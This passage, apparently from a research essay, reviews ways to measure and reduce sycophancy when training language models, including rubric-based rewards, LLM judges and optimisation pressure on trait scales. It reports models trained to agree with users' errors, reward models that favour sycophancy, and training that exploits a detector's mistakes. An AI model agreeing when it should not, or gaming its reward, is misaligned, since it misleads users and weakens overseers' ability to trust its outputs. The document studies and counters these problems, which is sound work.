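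Rewarding a model for a named desirable trait can also make it agree when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by having an LLM judge turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, then using the judge's scores to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when a value was emphasised than when it was suppressed.

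That effect is small, and the researchers selected the 20 values because they were likely to cause it. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about scales of care, because a judge asked about care may reward replies that avoid disagreement.

A researcher could find out by applying Feedback Forensics to the trait judgements. If judges asked which reply is more caring often pick the one that agrees with a user's error, they are probably confusing care with agreement. The researcher could then add to the question that care can include correcting the user, and repeat the comparisons.

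### Rewards built from rubrics

Some developers now replace the single reward score with scores for separate criteria, so that anyone can read the criteria, see which ones raised a reply's reward, and change one without collecting new preferences. A confident tone may raise a reply's score for clarity but shouldn't raise its score for accuracy.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria. It scores excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour. A single reply may not reveal sycophancy, so the grader also sees new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed.

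Gaebler and colleagues had language models rank replies according to the constitution. They then took 89 criteria that varied enough in their experiments and estimated how much weight each needed to reproduce the rankings. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Since sycophancy had its own weight, they could change that weight to a penalty. In an ordinary reward model, the same preference would have been spread across millions of parameters. Models trained with the corrected reward were much less influenced by users' opinions, including on topics left out of training.

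A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to difficult questions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o identified the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric that an LLM had written from the question alone.

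Their remedy starts with criteria based on eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, an LLM splits it into narrower ones. This addresses a problem seen in *JudgmentBench*, where good and mediocre documents often earned the same points. The method also removes duplicate criteria and gives overlapping ones less weight. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.3%.

Shen and colleagues also discard criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, which would be risky when measuring character. This filter makes sense for mathematics, but a more capable model can be more sycophantic, and the filter could then remove the criteria that detect sycophancy.

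### Criteria drawn from comparisons

Other researchers keep the criteria but apply them to pairs. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM lists the important differences between two replies, then writes weighted criteria for that pair, following a general guide to what matters. It scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average.

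For the café replies, the LLM might give a weight of 3 to testing the plan's assumptions and 1 to encouragement. If B is much better than A at testing assumptions (2) and slightly worse at encouragement (−1), its score against A is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1)/4, or 1.25. A developer who disagrees with the score can see whether the problem is a verdict, a weight or a missing criterion.

Jia and colleagues compared three kinds of reward. The first column of results gives each reward's average agreement with the correct or preferred answer on four benchmarks. The second gives the average score on five other tests for language models trained with that reward.

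| Reward | Agreement on benchmarks | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria applied to pairs | 89.4 | 71.3 |
| Criteria applied to single replies | 86.1 | 69.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 84.3 | 68.4 |

The first two rows use the same general guide and LLM judge, so the gap between them is evidence that comparing replies helps even when the judge has criteria. The gap is 3.3 points on the benchmarks and 1.9 points after training.

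The comparison with ordinary reward models is less even, because the judge using the criteria was a far larger model than the best ordinary reward model. When both used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, the judge with criteria averaged 82.6 and the ordinary reward model 77.6. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model judges content rather than style, the large judge beat the best ordinary reward model by only 0.2 points, although the gap was 9.8 points when both used Qwen3-8B. These results give some support to the claim that criteria make it harder to earn a high reward through style, but a good ordinary reward model can do almost as well.

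More than two thirds of the improvement after training came from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. None of these results shows that the method makes a model more honest or caring.

### Using a trait scale in training

A developer with a good scale of sycophancy could use it to audit a reward model, to choose between versions of a chatbot, or to provide the reward itself. Each use puts more optimisation pressure on the scale than the one before.

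To audit a reward model, the developer uses it to score replies that judges have already placed on the scale, then checks whether the more sycophantic replies get more reward. Replies must be compared only within the same scenario, because the zero point can differ between prompts, and they should be similar in length and accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for agreement with users' answers and found significant sycophancy in all of them, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. An audit doesn't affect the scale, because no model is trained on it.

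A developer who uses the scale to choose between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, is to some extent optimising for the score. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally honest and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 logits. The highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 0.37 logits more honest than average by luck. The developer can correct for this by measuring that checkpoint again on new scenarios. But if the judges consistently mistake something else for honesty, the selection will favour that too, and new scenarios won't correct for it.

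Using the scale as the reward puts the most pressure on it, because training reinforces anything that makes judges choose a reply. Suppose judges comparing replies for care give a model's reply 1.0 logit for protecting the user's interests and 0.5 for warm wording. If training makes the wording warm enough to earn 2.0 logits and leaves the protection unchanged, the new model beats the old one 82% of the time. The judges agree with one another and the SSR is high, even though the new model protects users' interests no better than the old one.

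The scale may have been quite accurate before this training. Remeli and Hardt found that irrelevant cues do little harm to a ranking when they correlate with the quality being measured, but training breaks that correlation.

A difference of this kind appeared on Chatbot Arena in 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. Using Feedback Forensics, Findeis and colleagues found that the Arena version was more verbose (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95), which means it showed more of each trait in nearly every pair. The analysis doesn't establish why the two versions differed, but a high place on the leaderboard for one would have been weak evidence about the other.

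Penalising sycophancy directly has the same weakness. For the model that agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, Shapira and colleagues' method would subtract 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing reply, which keeps the rate at 20% however strong the training. The method needs a detector that recognises agreement, even when it is conveyed through tone or omission, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training can exploit the detector's mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting one bias in a reward can redirect the pressure towards others. For example, a model that can no longer earn reward by agreeing might earn it by sounding more confident.

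A developer who trains on a trait scale therefore needs a separate measurement to check whether the training worked. It should use different scenarios and judges, and include people whose choices never enter the training data. A second LLM judge is not enough if both judges favour warmth, and in *Open Character Training* the judge had even written the example replies. Evidence of a different kind, such as the lying rate in the MASK benchmark, is safer still. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the separate measurement improves, that measurement gradually becomes a target too.
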